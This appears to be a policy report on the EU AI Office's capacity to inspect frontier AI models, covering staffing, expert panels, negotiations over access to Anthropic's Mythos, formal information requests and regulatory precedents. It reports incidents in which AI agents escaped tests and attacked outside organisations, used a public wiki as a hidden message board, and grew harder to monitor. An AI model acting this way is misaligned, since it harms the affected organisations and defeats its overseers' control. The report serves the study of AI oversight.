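If five evaluators need three months to study one model's internals, and ten of the safety unit's 40 people can do this work full time, the office can study eight models a year. If a dozen providers each release three important models a year, any one model has about a 22 percent chance of a deep inspection. The inputs are guesses, but the result is close to the 0.2 in the earlier deterrence example, where evaluators had to catch at least a third of faults for honesty to be the provider's better choice.

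Recruitment has been slow, and higher pay alone won't fix it. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faced informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that much of it preferred London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

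The office still hired some strong people, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, but senior posts stayed empty for a long time. The lead scientific adviser helps with model testing, and applications for the post closed in December 2024. About 20 months later, in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser.

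### What work on weights takes

Analysing weights takes specialists, computers, secure premises and methods that work. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills the memory of about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Retraining the whole model by standard methods takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 200 such chips, though methods that adjust only a small part of it need fewer. At €2 an hour per chip, 200 chips for three months would cost about €860,000. The office could afford that occasionally with the €46.5 million in funding that Transformer reports. Finding a safe place for the chips is harder, because an ordinary rented cloud is not secure enough for a closed model's weights. Hosted access removes both problems, since the provider supplies and guards the machines, but the office still needs specialists and methods, and the AuditBench experiments showed that even good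 methods miss a lot.

### Borrowed experts

On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 outside specialists to the scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They would more than double the safety unit if they worked full time, but most have university jobs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets it appoint a lead author and two contributors for each of the panel's tasks, so the panel provides about three part-time people for any one question. Under the regulation, the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

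The panel's own access to information is also limited. A lead author who wants the Commission to question a provider needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office can still refuse.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists some formidable members, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who co-founded Apollo Research and FAR.AI respectively, research organisations that test advanced models. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. But the Commission did not recruit the panel to study weights. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from cyber offence to measuring computing power. None of the eight was specifically the analysis of models'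 internals, although some members have that skill.

The Commission also buys expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender, divided into six contracts, for help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* put the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks at €1.8 million, cyber offence at €2 million and loss of control at €1.8 million. FAR.AI's staff announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that a group led by FAR.AI had won the CBRN contract. Over three years, the group will develop risk scenarios and tests, assess frontier models and try to get past their safeguards.

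Over three years, €1.8 million comes to €600,000 a year, shared among three partners and three subcontractors. At €100,000 a person, that pays for six people and leaves nothing for computing time. If all six contracts last three years, the whole tender pays for about 30 people, almost as many as the safety unit has. But most of the work FAR.AI announced can be done by prompting a model, so the contracts add more to API testing than to the study of weights.

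Governments also share these evaluators. SecureBio (2026), a partner in the FAR.AI group, already had a contract for similar tests with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Sharing evaluators saves each government from designing the same tests, but both might want the same specialists in the same week after a serious incident.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. ENISA can help with hacking risks, but probably not with biological weapons or a model that hides its abilities.

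Adding these resources together would count some people twice. Gleave sits on the panel while FAR.AI works under contract, and Abate is also listed as a panel member. Evaluations can also take panel members away from other work. If an evaluation under Article 92 would compromise a member's current work for the panel, the Commission has to give that work to another member.

### Whether the conflict rules leave enough people

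Independence is a difficult requirement because people who understand the internals of frontier models have usually learned about them inside the companies or under contract to them. Panel members may not work for a provider or have a contractual relationship with one. The 2025 regulation applies this only to relationships that could affect their independence, but the European Commission left out that qualification in its call for members. Without it, the rule could exclude an evaluator who signed a confidentiality agreement to test an unreleased model and, read literally, would exclude an academic with a paid chatbot subscription.

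The European Commission has a wider choice of experts for Article 92 evaluations, because a recent contract with a provider does not automatically disqualify them. It can also hire evaluators through ordinary EU procurement rather than rely on the panel or a standing list. It could probably appoint a firm that had tested a rival's model the previous year, provided the firm was independent by the time of the evaluation.

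Former employees are also eligible for the panel. Applicants had to declare jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the previous five years, but declaring an interest did not by itself rule them out. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, are on the panel.

Nationality may have restricted the choice of panel members more. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country in that group may have more than three. On the Commission's November list, 11 of the 60 members come from elsewhere, one short of the maximum. Seven countries, including France and Germany, have reached their limit. The rules for appointing evaluators from outside the panel contain no such quotas, so the Commission could hire more Americans or Britons that way.

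There are probably enough eligible people for a few serious evaluations at a time. The bigger problem is that they may not be able to afford to stay eligible. A testing organisation that earns most of its income from AI companies would have to give up some of that work to evaluate models for the Commission, and a share of €600,000 a year is unlikely to replace the lost income. If the Commission wants evaluators who don't depend on the companies, it will have to give them enough regular paid work to support themselves.

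### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company open its models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and others have regularly let it test models before release. In August 2025, it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. That is two to four times as many technical staff as the AI Office's safety unit had in 2026, depending on how large a majority Virkkunen meant. The institute started with £100 million, nearly two and a half times the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs.

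It's tempting to conclude that competence wins access where the law does not. There is a sensible reason why it might. In the earlier bargaining model, a provider grants hosted access if its cost, s, is below p × L, the expected loss from a formal demand. But a skilled evaluator also gives the company something useful, such as a warning about a weakness before criminals find it. If that is worth b, the condition becomes

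s − b < p × L

The British institute cannot make a formal demand, so p is zero and b has to be larger than s. Competence helps the AI Office too, because findings that are useful to the provider lower the p that the office needs. In the earlier example, findings worth €3 million to the provider would lower it from 2.5 to 1 percent.

However, the institute differs from the AI Office in several other ways, any of which could explain its access. One is that it started earlier. Britain set it up in 2023, when leading companies at the Bletchley Park summit were promising to let governments test their models. The AI Office opened in June 2024, and its powers began two years later. By then, the companies already had a working arrangement with the institute and may have seen little reason to start another.

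The American record makes competence look less important. The body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was less than a year old and had had little time to prove its skill. American companies do have other reasons to cooperate with their own government. An alliance could also explain the British case, since the UK shares intelligence with the United States and several leading AI companies have offices in London. But Anthropic's offer to ENISA shows that a company may also open a model to an EU body.

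Fear of punishment would explain all three cases. The British institute, the American center and ENISA cannot fine an AI provider under the AI Act. A company that lets British evaluators find a dangerous ability gets a warning and some time to fix it, whereas the same finding by the AI Office may lead to a fine or a restriction on sales. This seems the most convincing rival explanation, though three agencies are too few to settle the matter.

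Access may itself have helped the institute to recruit, because engineers who want to work on the newest models have a good reason to join an agency that already sees them before release. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

The AI Office could provide better evidence. If companies became less willing to open models voluntarily after August 2026, while its staff stayed about the same size, that would suggest they feared punishment. If access improved as the new recruits arrived, with the powers unchanged, competence would look more important. For now, it seems likely that competence helps an agency keep access, because companies will tire of testers who waste their time. But the British record doesn't show that more hiring alone would get the AI Office the same voluntary access, and the Office might not want to rely on such access, since companies can withdraw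 it.

### How wide the gap is at each depth

The gap between what the AI Office may demand and what it can analyse is narrowest for documents. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, wrote in December 2026 that the office's first requests were harder than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler concluded that the office had "done its homework". A lawyer who sells compliance advice has some interest in making the questions sound difficult, but this account is still better evidence of the office's ability than a headcount.

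The office has a modest gap in its capacity to test models through an API, but the gap is probably closing. The contractors are building tests, the safety unit can run them, and new staff will let it cover more models. The office also looks able to analyse source code and hosting infrastructure, at least for simple checks on safeguards, which suit a unit with many cybersecurity specialists.

The gap between what the AI Office may demand and what it can analyse is wide for white-box work on a provider's servers. A few people in the office and on the panel can probably do this work well, but they could not do it for every important model, and their methods would still miss some faults. Hiring more people will help the office examine more models. Better methods depend largely on research elsewhere, including at the companies, although a good new tool could let a small team do much more.

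The gap between what the AI Office may demand and what it can analyse is widest for a transfer of weights, because the office would need its own secure computers as well as the people and methods. It also has the least reason to close this gap, since it can answer most of the same questions through hosted access. The Commission would probably do more good by spending money on evaluators than on secure premises. Keeping those evaluators will also take some effort, because the posts planned for 2027 are contract positions and anyone who learns to examine frontier models in Brussels will be able to earn far more at the companies.

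## Whether the powers moved AI companies in 2026

From April to September 2026, the Commission tried to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and an EU agency eventually got it. The AI Office's powers took effect partway through, on 2 August, so the case is the best test so far of whether a power that is about to take effect changes what a company will agree to. The test is messy because a rival's offer, impatient finance ministers and the US government were also influencing Anthropic's choices.

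### How an EU agency got access to Mythos

Anthropic revealed in April that Mythos was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. It gave only a few large technology and Wall Street companies access before any wider release, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The EU immediately began pushing for access too. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access. Around the same time, Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice.

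The Commission then came closest to making an open threat. Its spokesman, Regnier, said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". According to Pisonero Hernández, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Parliament in June that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary". Both statements left the Commission free to decide later that it did not need access.

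In the week of 11 May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model that could also find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads the company's talks with the EU, made the offer in a letter. He said the aim was to help Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure defend themselves.

At the end of May, Commission officials arranged to meet Anthropic in San Francisco. *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, said that weeks of negotiation had produced no breakthrough, although the company had given the Commission "extensive information" about the model's risks. One person familiar with the talks said any decision on access would probably need US government approval. The White House, citing security, had recently rejected Anthropic's plan to give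 Mythos to several dozen more organisations, even though the US National Security Agency was already using it.

Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. But later in June, the US government blocked two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cornelißen cites the block as an example of how quickly European customers can lose a model. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and said that it would step up the talks.

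In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic admitted that its model had attacked three organisations during tests. Commission officials responded two days before the powers took effect, saying developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

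### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use a model. None of the published accounts of the negotiations mentions a request for weights or source code, and none describes its testing as an evaluation under Article 92, which would have required a formal request for access.

ENISA also wanted the model for defence rather than enforcement. European officials were worried about attacks on banks and power grids, and an agency that can test a hacking tool can help others prepare for it. The AI Office is responsible for checking whether Anthropic met its duties under the AI Act. ENISA's findings may well reach the office, but Anthropic did not have to give access to anyone with the power to fine it.

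It isn't clear that the Commission could have demanded Mythos even in August. Article 92 covers models on the EU market, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos from almost everybody. In May, Sioli said that Anthropic would come under the office's jurisdiction in August, but spoke of the precautions expected "if and when" it released Mythos to the public. A company may be able to keep its most dangerous model outside the Commission's power by not offering it to European customers, though it would lose those sales.

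### Why Anthropic agreed

At least five things could explain why ENISA got access when it did, and each suggests a different timetable.

| Explanation | Expected timing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The approaching power | An offer just before 2 August, or access soon after it | Offer two months before, access within six weeks after |
| Competition from OpenAI | An offer soon after OpenAI's | Offer about three weeks later |
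| Public pressure | Movement when complaints are loudest | Offer after a month of complaints from finance ministers, access after the July incidents |
| Clearance from Washington | No access while the US government objects | No access during the objections in May or after the block in June |
| Wider commercial release | Access at the same time as other new partners | Access three months after the first partners, with the release still restricted |

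Anthropic's offer and ENISA's actual access need separate explanations. Competition and public pressure are the most plausible explanation for the offer. Finance ministers across Europe had been demanding Mythos for their countries' banks, and OpenAI had just shown that an American company could be more forthcoming. The approaching legal power is a weaker explanation. Its start date of 2 August had been set in law two years earlier, so it cannot by itself explain why Anthropic made the offer at the end of May rather than in April. Regnier's warning was new, but a company that only wanted to avoid a formal demand could have waited until July.

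A better version of the leverage argument is that a provider can choose the terms by settling early. Anthropic's offer to ENISA was a smaller concession than letting in the AI Office, which fits the bargaining model. But the offer would also make sense if Anthropic simply wanted to help Europe defend its networks and ENISA was the obvious agency to approach.

Anthropic may not have needed much persuading. The White House had already stopped it from adding several dozen organisations, and by late May the company was urgently trying to expand access in Europe, according to one of the people quoted in the Miami Herald. If so, the Commission was pressing a company that mostly agreed with it, and the obstacle was the White House.

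The comparison with OpenAI supports the same conclusion. OpenAI offered access in May, before the power took effect, and ENISA had access to OpenAI's newest models before it had access to Mythos 5. Both companies faced the same power from the same date, so the power cannot explain the difference. The US block on Anthropic's models is a more plausible explanation, at least for the months after June.

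Wider commercial release partly explains ENISA's access, because ENISA joined a programme that Anthropic had designed to grow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in about June. ENISA already had an invitation by then, so it would probably have received the model in June if ordinary expansion were the only reason for its access.

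The timing that most favours the Commission's case is that ENISA, after months without access, got it within six weeks of the powers taking effect. As a rough estimate, this should raise a prior belief of 25 percent that the powers were decisive to 50 percent. The estimate assumes that the chance of access coming in those six weeks was 60 percent if the powers were decisive and 20 percent if they were not, with access in the second case equally likely in any of the 30 weeks from June to December.

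But if Washington relaxed its position over the summer, access around then was likely even without the powers. If that likelihood was 50 percent instead of 20, the 25 percent rises only to about 29. The estimate therefore depends on when the US government let Anthropic go ahead, and Regnier's quoted remarks do not give that date. The powers probably mattered if clearance came in early July and Anthropic still waited until after 2 August, but clearance in September would explain most of the timing without them.

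On present evidence, Washington seems to have had the most influence over when ENISA got access. The coming powers may have given Anthropic another reason to want to grant it, but Anthropic was also losing customers and trying to beat a rival, and those reasons would probably have been enough.

### How the US export directive limits EU leverage

A threat works only if the other side can give in. In the earlier bargaining example, the expected fine for refusing a formal demand was €500 million. Now suppose the US government forbids the provider to grant access and would impose penalties worth €1 billion for doing so. The provider will refuse even if the fine is certain. It can also argue for a smaller fine, because a company obeying its own government is less blameworthy than one hiding something.

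Such an order can be convenient for a company. Quartz reports that Anthropic treated clearance from Washington as a precondition for giving foreign governments access. Schelling would have recognised this as a strong bargaining position, since a negotiator who has no power to concede cannot be persuaded to. The Commission would have had trouble telling whether Anthropic was pressing hard for clearance or was glad not to have it. The constraint seems to have been real, because the White House also stopped Anthropic from supplying organisations that Anthropic wanted as partners.

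If the US government objects to a European agency using a model on Anthropic's servers, it will presumably object more strongly to sending a copy of the weights to Brussels. For the most sensitive American models, transferring weights would therefore require an agreement between governments, whatever the implementing regulation allows. The Commission seems to have anticipated this, since by late May it was trying to expand its discussions with the US about advanced models. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the meetings of euro-area finance ministers, said that Europe did not have "the luxury" of not trying to talk to Washington.

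The limit matters less for models that companies already sell in Europe. The US government has allowed Europeans to use those models, so it has less reason to object to European officials using them too, although it could still object to deeper access. The Commission can also threaten European sales, which American companies, and perhaps their government, would not want to lose. The EU therefore has the least leverage over the models that worry it most, because their makers have not released them and the US government may not allow it.

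### The first formal requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in the last week of August, starting with the mildest of them, written questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, describes two separate sets of requests. Some developers of the "most advanced" models had to answer questions about safety and security, and more than 30 companies were asked how they were complying with EU copyright rules. The figure of more than 30 that appears in most reports is therefore weak evidence of how many companies had to explain their safety practices.

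The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Ignoring the office's informal questions had led to a formal request, and ignoring that could lead to a second request and then a fine. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended this kind of small, believable escalation.

The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or an AI, whether through hacking or physical intrusion. They also covered how companies monitor the use of a model after release, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how much access they give external evaluators. The office therefore used its mildest power to ask about access, which its strongest power lets it demand. The answers should help the office, because a later demand for deep access is easier to justify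 if a provider has admitted that no outsider has ever had it.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients of the Commission's information requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to companies outside the informal talks, which would suggest that neither company received one. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu on 3 September, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients but acknowledged that the Commission had not published a full list.

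In October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both American companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to the two companies to October. The simplest explanation consistent with most of these reports is that the August round did not include OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they received their own requests some weeks later, after the summer's incidents had made friendly talks look inadequate. Huxiu's list would then be wrong,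 or at least early.

If that is right, the office rewarded cooperation by holding back its formal powers, then used them when cooperation produced too little, as the bargaining model requires. Other providers could learn that talking to the office earns some goodwill but does not protect them from those powers.

Both companies replied. This is the clearest example in 2026 of companies responding to one of the new powers, but it is a modest one, because answering letters is a much smaller concession than giving access to a model. It is less clear whether the replies contained more than the voluntary documents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that the Commission had asked the two companies for additional information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The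 Commission reportedly also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

### Incident reports and talk of recalls

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". If the threat of fines deters neglect, their reporting delays should be shorter after the powers applied than before.

The first case is hard to judge. On 5 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the problem weeks before publicly confirming it, but Regnier would not say when the report was filed. OpenAI could have filed it promptly in August or only when the story was about to break, and these two possibilities would support opposite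 conclusions about deterrence. Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. That sounds like mild dissatisfaction, although Regnier may have meant it as general advice.

On 11 September, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The attack came before the Commission could fine anyone, so it is not evidence of how companies behave under the threat of fines. It does show that such an incident can stay out of public view for more than three months.

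Regnier raised the possibility of recalls on the same day. Cornelißen thinks the Commission had not previously mentioned its harshest measure in public in connection with specific incidents, and considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, which made the threat less convincing.

If the remark was meant to frighten OpenAI and Anthropic, it had little visible effect. The AI Office still judged their voluntary documents insufficient. They might have sent even less without the remark, but companies that took the threat of a recall seriously would probably have sent everything the office might want. They may have thought that an agency with so few evaluators was not close to recalling a model.

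### The record of Article 92 so far

By 6 December 2026, four months after the powers took effect, there were no reports of an Article 92 decision requesting access to a model, a refusal of access or a fine. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the evidence is fairly direct. Stanciuc reports that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. For other providers, the only evidence is the lack of any announcement, and the Commission does not have to announce an evaluation.

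Four months is a short time for a new enforcer, and the office normally has to send formal requests for information before it can evaluate a model's compliance. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic sent voluntarily might not meet this requirement, because the office had not yet used its formal power to request them. The October requests could therefore be either preparation for an evaluation or a substitute for one.

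Some Europeans are already impatient. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, the German MEP who had wanted a much larger office, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needs the capacity to check providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, because the Act's strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

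Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission can build a case from documents alone, so a formal investigation can end in a fine without anyone looking inside a model.

The companies have a serious defence, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the break-ins happened during tests. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) said in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but by October lawyers were disputing how far the Act applies inside a laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans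 told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court disagreed, the Commission's powers would cover only the models that the companies had released.

Even with full jurisdiction, the Commission would have little use for weights in these investigations. It wants to know how the agents got out, how many organisations they reached and what the companies did when they found out. It can learn this from server logs, internal messages and incident reports, but not from the weights. An evaluation would be more useful for finding out whether a released model still tries to break out of a restricted environment. Evaluators would need to run the model with realistic tools and watch what it does, which they could do on the provider's servers.

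## What earlier regulators did with access to code and algorithms

There are no reports yet of the Commission demanding any model's weights, so evidence about what such a demand achieves has to come from older attempts to inspect companies' software. In those cases, legal power was a poor predictor of who got to see the code. British specialists read Huawei's source code for about a decade. American regulators caught Volkswagen cheating without reading any code, while the US futures regulator tried for more than four years to get easier access to trading firms' programs and failed. Authorities in Brussels and Paris have both made demands of X, the social media platform, about its recommendation algorithm.

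### Huawei's source code in Banbury

In 2010, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, to examine the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its few dozen specialists held British security clearances. In 2014, the government set up an oversight board led by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The board published its first annual report on the centre's work in 2015.

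Huawei let the centre inspect its source code, though no statute required it to, because it wanted to sell to British phone companies and the government could have made that very difficult. The centre had about as many people as the AI Office's safety unit had in 2026, but they had only one company to study and could spend years on it, so inspecting code should have had a better chance of working there than almost anywhere else.

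In its first three reports, the board said the arrangement had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. In July 2018, it said it could give "only limited assurance" of this. One reason was that nobody could match the code the specialists had read to the software running in British networks. A program called a compiler turns source code into the instructions a machine runs. Huawei's compilation process was so untidy that compiling the same code twice could give different results. The specialists might have spent years reading code that differed from what the phone companies had installed.

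The 2019 report was harsher. In one version of the software for mobile base stations, the centre found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Engineers would have to update each affected copy whenever someone discovered a flaw. The same software contained more than 600 calls to unsafe memory-copying functions, a well-known source of security holes, although safer versions were available. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018.

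Prompting or paperwork would probably not have produced these findings. However, the specialists found bad engineering, while politicians were mainly worried about a deliberate back door. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. But it could not promise that no back door existed, partly because a clever one would look like another careless mistake.

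The centre's record also gives little reason to expect inspection alone to deter. Huawei knew that capable people would read its code, so in terms of the earlier inspection game, the chance of inspection was close to 1 and the chance of detection was fairly high. It still shipped poor code for years. Deterrence lacked a penalty, because the centre could not fine anyone and operators could not easily remove equipment they had already installed. In 2018 Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the following March the board reported no material progress on the problems it had already raised.

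The government's final decision depended on a change in US export rules, which the specialists could not have found in the code. In January 2020, ministers allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G networks. In May, the United States tightened its export rules, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips, and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident about equipment built with replacement chips. In July, the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. Pressure from Washington was also strong, much as it was when ENISA was waiting for Mythos.

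Still, after ten years of reading code, experts could tell ministers how much nobody could vouch for. A government can act on that kind of doubt when deciding whether to let a supplier into its phone networks. The Commission would find it harder, because such doubt may not amount to the "serious and substantiated concern" that Article 93 requires.

### Volkswagen on the road

The people who exposed Volkswagen knew much less about its software than the Banbury specialists knew about Huawei's. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit that expected to show how clean American diesels were. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed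 the official laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

After the researchers published their results in May 2014, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December, it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's engineers tested some of the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and kept asking questions.

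Volkswagen needed approval from the two agencies before it could sell its 2016 diesels in the United States, and in the summer of 2015 they made clear that they would withhold it until the company explained the results. On 3 September, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. The EPA announced the violation two weeks later.

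This is the clearest success for leverage among these cases. The agencies could carry out their threat by doing nothing, which made it easy to believe, for the reasons Schelling gave. The AI Office is in a weaker position because EU law does not require a provider to get the office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. To keep a model off the market, the Commission has to take a formal step and defend it in court.

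The agencies also had evidence before they made the threat. Two sets of bad measurements and a failed recall had left Volkswagen with few explanations left to offer. If the agencies had withheld approval in 2012 and just asked whether it was cheating, the company would probably have said no and complained to Congress.

Europe had some of the same evidence and did much less with it. By 2011, the Commission's own research centre had measured diesel cars emitting far more on the road than in the laboratory, but no European authority found the cheating software before the Americans announced it. National authorities approved cars in Europe, often in countries that also made them, which may have made them less willing to act on the measurements.

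The case suggests that predictable tests deter poorly. Volkswagen eventually agreed to pay more than $20 billion in the United States, but it had been selling cars with the software there since the 2009 model year. The official test followed a published routine that the cars could recognise, so the company had little reason to fear getting caught.

Volkswagen also used the investigation to improve its cheating. In its later guilty plea, the company admitted that employees had used the update in the 2014 recall, which owners thought was a repair, to make the software better at recognising a test. This is the best argument for the Commission's power to make a provider stop logging evaluators' activity.

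Reading the code first probably wouldn't have caught Volkswagen's cheating sooner. American rules already required manufacturers to describe any device that changed the emission controls, and Volkswagen had left out the one it used to cheat. An inspector would have had to search an enormous engine program without knowing what to look for. Researchers in Bochum and San Diego did find the test-recognition logic in the software in 2017, but by then they knew it was there. The software's documentation had described that logic as related to noise.

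### Trading firms and Regulation AT

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, wanted to see trading programs after the flash crash of May 2010. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) describes how the Dow Jones index lost and recovered 1,000 points within 20 minutes that afternoon. Two years later, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

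In December 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), a package of rules that would have required firms to keep their source code and give it to CFTC staff on request. The agency could already get source code by subpoena, but a firm could challenge the subpoena before a federal judge. The package would also have required some traders to register and introduced several layers of risk controls. The commissioners voted for the proposal unanimously, according to a dissent attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

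A trading firm's source code is nearly its whole business, since a competitor with a copy could use the firm's strategies or trade against them. The agency received 54 letters on the proposal, and access to source code was among the main objections. After a public meeting in June 2016, it received another 19 letters, all expressing concern about the rules.

The CFTC then offered a compromise in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). Staff could have obtained source code only through a subpoena or a "special call", another kind of formal demand, and the commissioners would have had to approve either one by vote. The agency also narrowed the rules to an estimated 120 firms. The compromise didn't satisfy the main critics, because a special call would still have avoided the subpoena process. According to FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, the commissioners released the new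 version by 2 votes to 1. Christopher Giancarlo, who voted against it, objected mainly to the source code provision.

Giancarlo took over as the agency's acting chairman two months later, after Donald Trump became president, and the proposal stalled. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to withdraw it on 25 June 2020, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). The agency also said it would not pursue any rule that made firms hand over source code without a subpoena. One commissioner, Brian Quintenz, called the idea a "significant, and likely unconstitutional, overreach".

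The dispute over source code probably helped to defeat the rest of the package, although firms also disliked the registration and risk-control rules, and control of the agency had changed hands. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawal, conceded that some elements "may have been a bridge too far". Rostin Behnam, the other dissenter, argued that unhappiness with a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. If they are right, the demand for source code kept the agency from getting controls that it needed more.

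The code may not have helped much. Behnam's dissent quotes the official report on the 2010 crash, which found that interactions between trading programs could drain a market of buyers and sellers. An inspector who read each program separately could miss that. At Knight Capital, anyone reading the new code would have seen nothing wrong with it. Investigators found that a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, where long-forgotten code started trading.

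In place of Regulation AT, the agency proposed three principles that made the exchanges responsible for preventing disruption. Behnam complained that they were three sentences long and changed nothing. But exchanges can at least see how trading programs behave. When messages in one interest-rate futures market reportedly increased tenfold in the autumn of 2019, the exchange was able to raise its penalties for excessive messaging and begin cutting off repeat offenders without seeing anyone's code.

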